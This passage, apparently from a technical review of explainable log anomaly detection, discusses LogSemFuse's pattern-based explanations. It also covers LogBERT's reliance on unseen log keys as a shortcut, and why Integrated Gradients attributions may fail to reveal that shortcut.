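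Jabri, Ma and colleagues (2026) avoid attribution in *LogSemFuse*, arguing that LIME and SHAP score features without explaining what the system was doing. Their method looks for runs of one to three keys that are more common in anomalous training sessions than in normal ones, such as a responder exception followed by two "Received block" messages. It combines these matches with the output of an existing detector, rules that a language model wrote from groups of past anomalies, and the language model's own assessment of the session. The explanation lists the patterns and rules that matched.

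A match is an input to the final decision, so one can check whether the decision would change without it. But if only DeepLog raised an alarm, there may be no matching pattern, and any pattern that did match would not explain why DeepLog raised it. Fourteen people rated LogSemFuse's explanations 4.13 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.06 for explanations from a language model prompted directly. As with the chatbot, these ratings measure what people thought of the explanations.

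### A shortcut that attributions could have found

LogBERT has a known weakness that can be used to test attributions. The model hides some keys in a sequence and predicts them from the rest. In *LogBERT* (2021), a hidden key counts as anomalous if it isn't among the model's top candidates, much like DeepLog's rule. A key that never occurred in training is replaced with a special "unknown" token, which the model has never seen and is very unlikely to predict.

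Hofman compared LogBERT with a heuristic that scores a sequence by the share of its keys that never appear in the training data. He then moved normal sequences between the training and test sets so that more and more normal test sequences contained unseen keys, which makes the heuristic useless. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing.

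| Data | Anomalous sequences with an unseen key | Original split: LogBERT / heuristic | Most altered split: LogBERT / heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGL | 87% | 0.84 / 0.92 | 0.17 / 0.10 |
| Thunderbird | 99% | 0.73 / 0.98 | 0.03 / 0.09 |
| HDFS | 36% | 0.68 / 0.51 | 0.04 / 0.04 |

In the original split, fewer than 1% of normal sequences had an unseen key. The heuristic beat LogBERT on BGL and Thunderbird, and the performance of both collapsed as the splits changed. Hofman concludes that LogBERT's reported performance depended on this shortcut.

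The evidence is strong for BGL and Thunderbird but more mixed for HDFS. Only 36% of the anomalous HDFS sequences contain an unseen key, and LogBERT did clearly better than the heuristic, so it must have used something else as well. LogBERT may also have learned something about normal sequences despite the collapse, because if every unseen key causes a false alarm, the false alarms can hide what it learned.

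Hofman then scored individual events by hiding one key at a time and measuring how badly LogBERT predicted it. Their agreement with the administrators' labels on BGL also depended heavily on the split, with a correlation of 0.92 in the original split and 0.23 in the most altered one. These scores measure how unexpected each event was, but unlike attributions, they don't identify which other events made it unexpected.

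A faithful attribution should show that LogBERT relies on unseen keys, but the usual procedure could easily miss this. When LogBERT hides the unseen key, that key is no longer an input and can't receive a score, just like the eleventh event in DeepLog. When LogBERT hides a different key, the unseen key is an input and could score highly. But if the baseline is the unknown token, a common choice for text, the unseen key matches the baseline, so IG gives it a score of exactly zero.

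Apparently no one has published a test of whether gradient attributions expose this shortcut. Such a test could use Thunderbird with Hofman's original split. It would replace each unseen key with a familiar one, recompute the anomaly score for the whole sequence, and keep the cases where the alarm stops. In those cases the unseen keys were necessary for the alarm, whether LogBERT was predicting them or using them as context. The test would then compute attributions for the same whole-sequence score, counting each key's contribution both as a prediction target and as context, and measure how often the unseen keys rank first.
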